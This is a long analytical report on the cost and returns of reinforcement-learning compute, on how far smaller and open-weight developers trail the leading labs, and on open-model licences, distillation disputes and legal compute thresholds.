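OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, four months after the full version of o1. OpenAI said it had raised both training compute and the model's thinking time by another order of magnitude, and Fortune (2025) reported that training compute was about ten times o1's. OpenAI did not specify which part of training it meant, but Epoch AI concludes from a chart shown at the launch that it almost certainly meant RL alone. The earliest version of o1 on that chart scored about 25 percent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. If that compute included pretraining, the model could hardly have solved any of the problems.

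xAI made a similar statement in July 2025. It said that Grok 4 had used ten times as much RL compute as Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. xAI also showed a chart in which Grok 4's RL compute appeared to equal its pretraining compute. If the chart was to scale, xAI had already used up the cheap part of the growth, because another tenfold increase in RL would have multiplied the cost of the whole training run.

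OpenAI seems to have made most of its progress in this period without a new base model. Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from GPT-4o, and that the labs focused mainly on RL compute. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less total training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and larger model. This suggests that a strong base model can support several generations of reasoning models, which would help a small developer. But the developer would also have to pay for the RL that separates those generations.

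### When the growth has to slow

In May 2025 Epoch AI estimated how long the tenfold increases could last. OpenAI had not disclosed o1's RL compute, so Epoch used R1's instead, about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. (A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, the unit researchers use to measure training compute.) If o1 used about as much as R1, o3 used about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest training runs at the time used more than 10²⁶ FLOP across all stages.

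If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold in a year, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Starting from o3's level in April 2025, RL would catch up with a 10²⁶ total in about six months, even allowing for the total's growth. After that, RL compute could grow only about fourfold a year. Epoch AI gave a looser forecast of "perhaps within a year" because its starting figure was so uncertain.

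The starting figure was probably too high. Epoch AI put the cost of R1's RL at about $1 million, but DeepSeek later disclosed that the RL and its data cost $294,000. If spending grows tenfold every four months, starting from about a third as much delays the forecast by only about two months.

Good test scores are weak evidence of how much RL a model had. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model, went through only 90 RL steps, each with eight attempts at each of 64 problems. Epoch AI estimates that these roughly 46,000 rollouts used less than 0.01 percent as much compute as the model's pretraining. Phi-4-reasoning still scored well because Microsoft had first fine-tuned it on the outputs of OpenAI's o3-mini, so much of its ability came from OpenAI's RL.

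DeepSeek has disclosed more than the American labs about how it divides its compute. RL took only about 5 percent of the total for R1. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that by December 2025, DeepSeek's spending on post-training (the stages after pretraining, including RL) exceeded 10 percent of its pretraining cost. If pretraining cost at least V3's $5.6 million, post-training cost more than $560,000, about twice as much as for R1.

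A doubling in eleven months is modest next to the leading labs' tenfold increases. DeepSeek gives three reasons why open-weight models do worse on hard tasks: their developers spend too little on post-training compute, the models process long texts inefficiently, and they are less capable as agents.

DeepSeek's results show how much a developer could still achieve with a modest RL budget. DeepSeek used RL to train separate specialists in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search. It then distilled them into one model and trained that model with thousands more RL steps. One variant, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and matched Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning within weeks of Gemini 3 Pro's release. DeepSeek trained this variant only on reasoning, and its performance depended partly on much longer answers, which users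 had to pay for. DeepSeek released its next generation, V4, in April 2026, and its developers placed it "3 to 6 months behind" the frontier, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*.

### Experiments cost more than the final run

Denain and Wu's estimate that final runs took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 relies on an earlier calculation by Epoch AI. Press reports of investor documents gave $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion as one year's share of a research bill spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed the bill was spread over two years, so it counted $2 billion for research, which brought the total to $5 billion. Running models for customers cost another $1.8 billion.

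Most of the roughly $500 million for final runs probably went to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, which would cost between $173 million and $792 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The first reasoning models were far cheaper. Epoch AI assumes that o1 and its relatives used between 1 and 30 percent of the compute of their base models, mainly GPT-4o. At the efficiency of a typical pretraining run, that compute would cost between $160,000 and $24 million.

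RL uses GPUs less efficiently than pretraining, so the true cost could be several times higher. Even $100 million would have been only 2 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing that year. The larger expense was finding out that the method worked and how to make it work well. Epoch AI treats o1 as a major algorithmic innovation because its gains did not come from a lot more training compute.

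That kind of discovery is hard to keep exclusive, and DeepSeek published a working recipe within months. Refining the recipe now also appears to be expensive, since the ScaleRL study used 400,000 GPU-hours.

The two smaller companies in Denain and Wu's comparison had budgets that a large startup could raise. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing over a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. Denain and Wu suggest that such companies can learn from the leaders through published papers, rumours and the leaders' own models. Anthropic says that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. But copying may not explain why MiniMax spent a larger share of its computing budget on final runs than the other two companies in the comparison, because about 40 percent of its final-run spending went on one family of video models. Without those models, MiniMax's share falls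 to about 12 percent, close to Z.ai's.

### The price of environments

A developer that multiplies its RL compute by ten also needs harder problems, more problems, or both. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI wrote that a shortage of suitable problems could stop RL from scaling even at a lab with plenty of GPUs.

DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 task prompts for V3.2, mostly automatically. Labs rarely publish what they pay outside suppliers for comparable work. As a rough estimate, if a specialist at $100 an hour needed three hours to write and check each task, 85,000 tasks would cost $25.5 million, almost 90 times DeepSeek's reported cost for R1. A leading lab could easily pay that, but a university would have to generate its tasks automatically or use public ones.

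### The case for a durable lead

A company with more compute can run longer RL training and many more experiments. These experiments lead to better recipes, and some differences between recipes show up only in runs too long for a poorly funded group to afford. The resulting models bring in revenue, which pays for more compute. If each of these steps holds, the leaders pull further ahead each year, and a follower who copies last year's recipe never catches up.

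Leading developers' spending makes the argument plausible. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on research computing at about $5 billion in 2024 and a projected $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing of all kinds in 2026. According to Fortune, Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in a November 2026 securities filing, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is almost 6,000 times the total funding Prime Intellect has raised.

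Much of this money will pay for serving customers, which doesn't by itself make the next model better. A company that has promised to buy years of computing must also keep earning enough to pay for it, and it could suffer badly if cheaper rivals took its customers. Like small developers, the leaders can rent computing instead of owning it, but they differ from Prime Intellect in how much they can rent. Epoch AI notes that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google.

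Epoch AI estimates that most of the world's AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier development, so a leading lab can grow for a time by taking a larger share of it. After that, continued scaling would require the whole industry to build faster, when its capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Epoch AI thinks building faster would take dramatic economic changes.

The strongest evidence against a durable lead is how quickly others have caught up so far. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI expects any capability that appears at the frontier to be widely available in less than a year. It infers that a company can't make money from a fixed level of ability for long and has to keep improving its models or sell something else. On this view, the leaders stay ahead only by continuing to spend, so how much they gain from that spending matters a great deal.

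### Ord's argument about logarithmic returns

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who also studies the economics of AI, thinks that the leaders gain surprisingly little from scaling RL. His *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) starts from two charts that OpenAI published with o1. In these, increasing RL compute about a hundredfold raised AIME accuracy from about 33 to 66 percent, while a similar increase in thinking time per question raised it from about 20 to 80 percent.

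Both lines are roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase adds about the same number of points:

gain from RL ≈ 15 points × log₁₀(increase in RL compute)

gain from longer thinking ≈ 30 points × log₁₀(increase in thinking)

Going from 20 to 80 percent therefore takes either 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much RL. In the chart from o3's launch, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy from about 26 to 88 percent, or 15.5 points for each factor of ten, which is consistent with the first formula. The formulas apply only to the middle of the range, since no model can score more than 100 percent.

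Early increases in RL were worth the compute despite these poor returns, because RL compute started from almost nothing. Suppose a lab's RL compute is 1 percent of its pretraining compute, and the lab keeps multiplying it by ten.

| RL compute relative to pretraining | Total training compute (pretraining = 1) | Increase over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
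| 100% | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 1,000% | 11.00 | 5.5 times |
| 10,000% | 101.00 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's figures, each row adds about as much ability as the one before, but the first increase takes 9 percent more compute and the third takes 450 percent more. In October 2025, Ord thought that xAI had reached the row where RL compute equals pretraining compute and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close to it. He expected perhaps one more jump from a tenfold increase before cheap RL scaling ended.

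Each major generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Ord combines several rough conversion rates to estimate that a similar jump from RL alone would need a millionfold increase in RL compute. For Grok 4, which xAI trained on 200,000 GPUs, he calculates that this increase would use five years of the world's electricity. The figure is very imprecise, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for such a run to be practical.

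Part of the reason is that RL extracts little information from each attempt. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* calculates that a model early in pretraining can learn up to 16 bits from every token it predicts. In RL, a score of right or wrong carries at most one bit for the whole attempt, which is at most 0.0001 bits per token if the attempt is 10,000 tokens long.

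A fixed disadvantage of this kind increases the compute RL needs, which shifts the line to the right but doesn't explain why it is so shallow. Longer rollouts might explain the slope. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during training. If rollout length rises in proportion to the number of updates, total compute rises with the square of that number. A developer that uses 100 times as much compute then gets only ten times as many updates, and the line is half as steep as it would be with rollouts of constant length.

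### What logarithmic returns mean for a follower

Ord's argument is about the leaders' own prospects, but it also weakens the case for a durable lead. If each tenfold increase in RL compute adds a fixed number of points, the gap between two developers depends on the ratio of their compute. A developer with a hundredth of the leader's RL compute would score about 30 points lower in the middle of the AIME range, whether the leader spends $10 million or $10 billion. To keep that gap, the leader has to maintain the ratio, which means spending vastly more each year.

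The follower can also make up part of the difference by having the model think longer about each answer. On Ord's figures, a model with a hundredth of the RL compute needs about ten times as much thinking to reach the same score. If an answer normally costs 10 cents, it would then cost $1. A research group that needs 10,000 hard answers would pay an extra $9,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a larger RL run. A company that serves a billion answers would pay an extra $900 million and would do better to spend the money on training.

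Extra thinking can't make up for less training when a task needs skills that the weaker model never learned. Long programming jobs, for example, require using tools and recovering from mistakes. RL also teaches a model to make use of long reasoning, so a follower needs a fair amount of RL before it can trade more thinking for less training.

### Replies to Ord

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but considers the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure thin. OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes of its o1 charts, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few points. All the RL curves come from one company and one kind of mathematics test.

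Better methods can also make the line steeper. In the ScaleRL study, the best recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard version of GRPO, though the study used far less compute than o1 or o3. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of the cost. Since then, developers have had strong reasons to improve their algorithms and tasks, and much of their RL has gone into areas other than mathematics and programming, where gains don't show up in Ord's charts.

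This seems to fit later events better. Leading models improved greatly in the year after Ord wrote, so progress continued even if cheap RL scaling ended. His point about cost is harder to dismiss. *How well does reinforcement learning scale?*, a preprint of the same argument, concludes that most further gains from RL will require models to reason for longer, which raises the cost of every use. Epoch AI agrees that new abilities usually arrive with longer outputs, but expects the extra cost of each new ability to be temporary.

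It bases this on how quickly the price of a given ability falls. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Across several tests, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost falls five to ten times a year, but warns that small distilled models may perform better on tests than in actual use.

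### How long a follower needs

A simple model combines these trends. Suppose reaching the leader's present level costs as much as the leader's current yearly budget, and a follower has a share s of that budget. The cost of the level falls at a yearly rate c as methods and chips improve, and the follower's budget grows at a yearly rate h. The follower can afford the level after

t = ln(1/s) ÷ (c + h) years

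If the level becomes five times cheaper to reach each year, c is ln 5, or 1.61. If the follower's budget doubles each year, h is ln 2, or 0.69. Together these make a tenfold gain each year, so c + h is ln 10, or 2.30. A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget therefore lags by ln 100 / (c + h), which is 4.61 / 2.30, or two years.

The lag depends on the logarithm of the budget, so even a very large difference in budget produces a lag of only a few years. OpenAI spent about half of its computing budget on research in 2025. If the share is the same in 2026, it will spend about $25 billion on research computing. The table compares some smaller budgets with that figure.

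| Follower's yearly budget | Share of $25 billion | Lag at a tenfold yearly gain | Lag at a fivefold yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million, slightly more than Z.ai spent | 1/100 | 2.0 years | 2.9 years |
| $16.7 million, Ai2's computing for Olmo 3 | 1/1,500 | 3.2 years | 4.5 years |
| $5 million, the rough total for INTELLECT-3 | 1/5,000 | 3.7 years | 5.3 years |
| $33,000, a year of a professor's computing grant | 1/750,000 | 5.9 years | 8.4 years |

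The tenfold gain may be too high. Epoch AI's figure of five to ten times a year is for the cost of running models, and the cost of training one to the same level may fall more slowly. If training costs fall threefold a year and the follower's budget doubles each year, a follower with a hundredth of the leader's money needs 2.6 years. If its budget doesn't grow, it needs 4.2 years.

So far the follower's share and lag have stayed constant. If the leader's budget grows faster than the follower's, at a rate g, the share shrinks and the lag grows by (g − h) ÷ (c + h) years every year. OpenAI's computing budget roughly tripled in 2026. If the leader triples its budget each year and the follower doubles its own, the follower's share falls from 1/100 to about 1/340 in three years, and its lag grows from 2.0 years to 2.5. If the follower's budget stayed flat and the cost of reaching a given level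 fell to a fifth each year, the lag would grow from 2.9 years to 4.9 over the same period.

Real followers have done better than this. Z.ai's $216 million was about 1/23 of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which gives a lag of 16 months at the tenfold rate. The best open-weight models trailed by an average of about four months in early 2026. The obvious reason is that the model charges a follower the full price of discovering everything for itself. If copying lets it reach the same level for a fraction f of what the leader paid, the lag becomes

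t = ln(f/s) ÷ (c + h)

To cut Z.ai's 16 months to four, f has to be about 9 percent. That is close to the share of OpenAI's research computing that went to final runs, which is all a follower would pay for if it got the experiments for free. The match is probably a coincidence, since Z.ai spent most of its own research computing on work other than final runs. Tests may also overstate how well followers' models perform, and the four-month average covers the best models from any open-weight developer. But f still has to be well below 1 to fit the record, and it was even lower for Prime Intellect because other companies had paid for its base model and most of its fine-tuning data.

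Copying shortens a follower's lag far more than cheaper rollouts can. At a growth rate of tenfold a year, reaching a level for a tenth of its original cost saves the follower a year. Cutting every bill by a third makes its budget go 1.5 times as far, which saves ln 1.5 ÷ 2.30 years, or 64 days. Ai2 could have saved about 21 percent of its RL bill, which is worth 37 days, or 3.6 percent of its total computing bill, which is worth six days. The gain from dispersal also comes only once. If the leader triples its budget in a year while the follower doubles its own, the follower's budget shrinks by a third relative to the leader's, which cancels the benefit of a one-third saving.

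### Rollouts that could run anywhere

OpenAI hasn't published the cost of its latest RL runs, but its overall spending allows a rough estimate. If final runs still take a tenth of $25 billion in research computing, they cost $2.5 billion a year. If RL accounts for half of that and most of it goes into one flagship model, the RL run costs up to $1.25 billion. Each of these shares could easily be wrong by a factor of two, though the result is in the range Amodei predicted.

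If rollouts took 64 percent of the cost, as they did in Ai2's RL, they would cost $800 million. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 400 million GPU-hours, enough to occupy 46,000 GPUs for a year. In principle, nearly all of this work could run at dozens of sites on several continents.

Renting those rollouts for a third less would save $267 million and cut the total to $983 million. Even if volunteers supplied all 46,000 GPUs for free, the learner would still cost $450 million, about 90 times the total cost of INTELLECT-3. With more efficient rollout software of the kind Cassano described, rollouts might make up only a quarter of the run's cost, and the same discount would save $104 million.

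Dispersal could let a company with a billion dollars carry out such a run even if it can't find enough GPUs in one place, but a company with $5 million could pay for only about a day and a half of a year-long run.

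## Who supplies the open-weight base models

A developer with enough money for a useful RL run still needs a base model to train. Z.ai paid to develop the base model for INTELLECT-3, Moonshot paid for the one used in Composer 2, and Alibaba paid for the ones used in the cheap reproductions of 2025. Most of the strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies.

Anyone can download a model that is three to ten months behind the best public models, depending on the estimate. However, the newest base models are too large for most small developers to train, and their licences are getting stricter.

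### What the free models cost to make

Suppliers rarely publish their training costs. In November 2025, a source close to Moonshot told CNBC that the company's Kimi K2 Thinking model had cost $4.6 million to train (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, replied that this was not an official number and that research and experiments made up a major part of the cost (Lv, 2025).

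Epoch AI gives a formula for turning training compute into money:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

The peak in this formula is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours for V3 imply that it achieved about 33 percent of that peak. At this efficiency and $2 per GPU-hour, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1.7 million. The table applies this rate to Epoch AI's compute estimates.

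| Model | Release | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost of final training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 671 billion | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $7.1 million |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 355 billion | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $7.5 million |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 235 billion | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | $8.2 million |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 1.04 trillion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $9.9 million |

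Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times the figure for Kimi K2.5.

All four families have newer versions. DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, followed by GLM-5.3. According to the investor Tunguz, Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, on July 19. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token, compared with 32 billion active for K2.5. If Moonshot used as many training tokens as for K2.5, training K3 took 3.25 times as much compute as K2.5, or about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would cost $32 million at the same rate.

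The research behind K3 probably cost several times more than the final training run. If that run cost $32 million and took the same share of research computing as final runs did at MiniMax or Z.ai, a rough guess for the research budget is $140 million to $260 million. Moonshot could afford that, having raised $2 billion in May at a valuation of more than $20 billion (Fortune, 2026). All the money Prime Intellect had raised by the time it trained INTELLECT-3 would not have covered even K3's final run.

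### A free model can still be too big to train

Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so a single copy for generating rollouts needs at least 20 H100s, or 49 of the gaming cards that ECHO-2 used. The learner needs far more memory, because it stores gradients and running averages alongside the weights. A common setup takes about 16 bytes per parameter:

2.8 trillion × 16 bytes = 44.8 terabytes = 560 H100s

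Those 560 GPUs have to be in one place on a fast network, and that number leaves no room for the rollouts the learner trains on. INTELLECT-3's learner, by comparison, had 128 GPUs. A developer can avoid much of this requirement by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the rest fixed, or by choosing a smaller base. But full RL on the strongest open-weight base still requires many GPUs at one site, which dispersal was supposed to make less necessary.

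A few companies now do this work for others. Applied Compute offers its customers full training of K3, but *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) reports that the company had to redesign parts of its training system for a model of that size. Analysts cited by Outlook Business expect few users to run K3 on their own hardware because of the cost.

### Who has to pay under Kimi's licence

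Epoch AI classes the four models in the table as unrestricted. Moonshot added one condition to its licence with Kimi K2 in July 2025, requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The Kimi K3 licence keeps that rule and adds a stricter one for companies that sell access to the model.

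Moonshot AI defines "Model as a Service" as giving outsiders access to run or fine-tune a model, with meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data. A company in this business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates took in more than $20 million over any 12 months, including revenue unrelated to K3. Purely internal use is exempt from both rules, as is use through Moonshot or its certified partners.

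The effect on small developers depends on how they get their computing:

- A university that trains K3 on its own or rented GPUs and publishes the result owes nothing. It has to include the copyright and licence notices.
- A company that builds K3 into a coding assistant also owes nothing, because the definition leaves out products that offer the model only through specific features. It must display the name once the product is large enough.
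- Prime Intellect, with annualized revenue of more than $100 million, would need an agreement before it could sell hosted RL on K3, since its customers control the training data.

The new rule therefore affects the hosted services that let small developers avoid spending capital up front. The newsletter Interconnected calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

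Moonshot has been asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3 services, according to a Reuters report relayed in China Economic Review's *China’s Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over revenue sharing* (2026). If a training host had to pay the same share and passed all of it on to customers, a run that would have cost $100,000 would cost $143,000. If dispersal then cut that price by a third, the run would still cost $95,000, so the fee would cancel almost all of the saving. But the talks were at an early stage, and Moonshot may charge less for training than for serving.

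MiniMax set stricter terms for its M2.7 model. The licence quoted by BestHub requires written permission for any commercial use, including deploying versions that others have trained further. Under those terms, a startup could run RL on the model as an experiment but would need MiniMax's approval to sell the result.

### Suppliers outside China

The American chip company NVIDIA publishes the Nemotron models. The model directory Best AI Roundup lists the largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, at 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active (*MoonshotAI*). NVIDIA also publishes much of its pretraining data, which may help other developers more than the weights do. About 70 percent of the 12.5 trillion tokens used to train Motif 3, a model with an emphasis on Korean, came from NVIDIA's collection; *Motif 3* (2026) lists the datasets. A developer that starts from such a collection still has to pay for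 the training run but spends much less on gathering and cleaning text.

Arcee, a small American company, released Trinity Large in January 2026, with 400 billion parameters and a permissive licence. It put the cost of the whole Trinity family at about $20 million, including GPU time, data and salaries. That is probably the best available estimate of what independence from the Chinese suppliers costs, although Trinity Large is much smaller than K3's base model.

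Larger companies joined later in the year. According to The Next Web, Paris-based Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October. Amazon followed with Ergo on December 1. Ergo passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI. On Raschka's measure, Ergo was 84 days further behind the frontier than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

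Thinking Machines, an American lab, released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence in July. Fortune reports that the lab generated some of its early post-training data with Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model.

A small developer that lost access to new Chinese models would therefore still have several models to choose from. It would lose a few months of progress on the overall frontier, and perhaps more in particular subjects.

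### How far behind the best open models are

Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model of late 2026, is K3 with much more post-training. Moonshot announced it on October 23, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release of the weights in early November. It scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at launch, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 53 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

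Six weeks later, it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis revised the index in between. But Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2 by then, so any general match the October scores showed lasted only a few weeks.

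Estimates in months vary by a factor of two or more. One comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, and another from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested hacking skills.

| Measurer | Open-weight model | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available each day | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
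| CAISI, general tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8 months |
| AISI, hacking | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 3, 2026 | 3 months |

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as catching up. Epoch AI repeatedly resampled its test results and treated an open model as level with an older closed one if it came out ahead in at least 5 percent of the samples. Under this lenient standard, the average lag was four months. It grew to six months when Epoch AI required its best estimate of the open model's performance to be higher than the closed model's.

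The measured lag depends even more on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models lagged by four to six months on the public tests and by eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models to public tests more aggressively, which would explain the difference. CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 is also longer than the three to six months that DeepSeek gave.

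All of these figures leave out models that the leading labs have built but not released. They also contain little information about cost. K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so its per-token price understates the cost of using it.

Average scores also hide differences between subjects. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter open model that beats GPT-5.6 Terra on one test of tool use but clearly trails closed models on expert-level science, where INTELLECT-3 and Olmo 3 were also weak.

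### Finished models and bases

These comparisons all use finished models, but a small developer needs a base with room to improve. K3.1 Pro already includes large-scale RL across hundreds of domains, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Anyone who downloads it gets that training for free, but may gain little from further RL. Prime Intellect gained only about two points when it started from QwQ-32B, which had also been through RL.

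Moonshot's score on its long-horizon coding test rose from 55.95 with K3 to 61.2 with K3.1 Pro. The post-training that produced this gain was "substantially larger" than K3's, and Moonshot did not give its cost. If a company with Moonshot's budget and staff gains about five points, a university with a few hundred thousand dollars should expect a smaller gain in general ability, though it might still do well in a narrow domain that Moonshot neglected.

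Moonshot is more pessimistic about RL on existing bases. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argues in its K3 report that open developers have spent two years improving post-training while their bases stayed at around a trillion parameters. If that continued, their models would become more alike and fall further behind the best closed ones. Moonshot has an interest in making this argument, since it had just built the largest open base. Cursor's large gains with Composer 2.5, which uses a trillion-parameter base, are some evidence against the argument, though only in coding.

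### Why companies give weights away

Open weights bring in customers. Moonshot's annualized revenue passed $100 million in early March 2026, about a month after it released K2.5 (CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026)), and later passed $200 million. Some businesses offered to prepay to secure capacity. K2.5 was also a good model, so openness doesn't explain all of this growth. Still, few Western businesses had heard of Moonshot, and offering them a free download costs less than hiring a sales force to get them to try its product.

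Publishing weights also lets other companies supply the GPUs. The Standard reported that when K3 launched in July, demand exceeded Moonshot's capacity within 48 hours and the company stopped taking new subscribers. A company loses little by letting others serve customers it has to turn away, especially if it collects 30 percent of the revenue.

NVIDIA and Amazon have a steadier reason to publish models than startups that have to make money from the models themselves, because NVIDIA and Amazon sell the chips and computing that people need to run them. They could keep releasing weights after those startups stop.

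### What could end the supply

Revenue pressure has already made some models less open. Other hosts can undercut the developer of a free model, which is a problem for a company preparing to sell shares, as Moonshot is. *China's AI firms are winning global attention but not the profit race* (2026) describes the K3 licence as part of a shift towards sustainable revenue. Alibaba offers some models, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through its own service. Most likely, companies will gradually move to publishing smaller or older models and keeping the best for paying customers.

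Security concerns are growing too. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on browsers that had not yet received them, for roughly $1,000 per release across six releases. A developer can't withdraw weights once people have copied them, and AISI, quoted by The Decoder, warns of a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". Moonshot said it had removed hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). That approach keeps the weights available but sacrifices some ability. A government could go further and forbid releases or ban the use of Chinese models, a risk that Interconnected raises for K3 in the United States.

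Limited computing power could slow the suppliers even if no one decides to stop releasing weights. Moonshot already lacked enough GPUs to serve K3's users in July, and the American chip rule of November 2026 may worsen that shortage.

Competition among the suppliers makes a sudden halt less likely, because if one company stops publishing, the others gain users. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported that in October K3.1 Pro overtook recent models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek on the Artificial Analysis index. But the suppliers share a home country and depend on much the same chips, so one policy in Beijing or Washington could affect them all at once.

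After a halt, people would keep the models they already have. Developers could continue to train K3.1 Pro for years, but they would fall further behind as the frontier advanced. A base that is three months behind today would be 15 months behind after a year, minus whatever ground developers could recover with their own RL.

### Do the open models depend on the closed ones?

The leading labs complain that some of these free models got part of their ability from closed ones. The most specific accusation is from Anthropic, which counted more than 13 million exchanges between MiniMax and Claude. In 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling a model from Anthropic, as The Decoder reported. Moonshot denies this and told China's National Business Daily that Kimi K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, according to Channel Insider's *Moonshot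 AI Seeks 30% Kimi K3 Revenue Share From US Cloud Giants*.

That reply doesn't settle the matter, because a developer can invent a new architecture and also train it on someone else's outputs. The public evidence against Moonshot is also thin. The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at writing software exploits fits the accusation, but a weakness in one field could have many causes, and CAISI based its estimate of K3's hacking ability on a single test with 41 tasks.

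Databricks, a data company that hosts Kimi models, forbids its customers to use the models' outputs to train a competing system. The licence for Kimi K3's downloadable weights contains no such ban, so a developer that runs its own copy can distil from it freely.

Distillation on the alleged scale could shape how a model reasons and uses tools, but it could supply little of the model's general knowledge. If the 13 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens each, they would total 26 billion tokens, and Motif 3's pretraining used about 480 times as many. For fine-tuning, though, 13 million examples is a very large number, about 16 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models. The accusation, if true, therefore concerns the later stages of training, where a follower would otherwise have to pay for its own experiments and RL.

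The follower model from the OpenAI budget comparison gives a sense of what losing this shortcut would cost. There, copying of all kinds let a company like Z.ai reach the leaders' level four months later for about 9 percent of what they had paid. Suppose the labs blocked distillation completely and this doubled the follower's cost, to 18 percent. The lag would grow by

ln 2 ÷ 2.30 = 0.30 years

or about 16 weeks, for a total of nearly eight months. The doubling is only an assumption, and the true effect could be much smaller if the suppliers' denials are accurate.

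A small developer that trains on one of these bases would also get it later, and would have no cheap way to avoid the delay. Blocking distillation would also stop the developer from falling back on buying a stronger model's outputs, so it could distill only from open-weight models. It would then need to do more RL of its own while waiting longer for its base models.

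## How compute thresholds in law treat RL on an open base

A developer that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further may take on legal duties, depending mostly on how much compute the training used. California, New York and the European Union all use training compute, measured in FLOP, to determine which AI developers they regulate.

INTELLECT-3 is far below the American thresholds and probably creates no duties for Prime Intellect in Europe either. Composer 2 and 2.5 are also below the American thresholds, but they probably pass the European one for the most capable models. These laws can therefore apply, at least in Europe, to a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on an open base. They do not cover RL that uses only a few percent of the compute that went into the base, even though such RL can transform a model.

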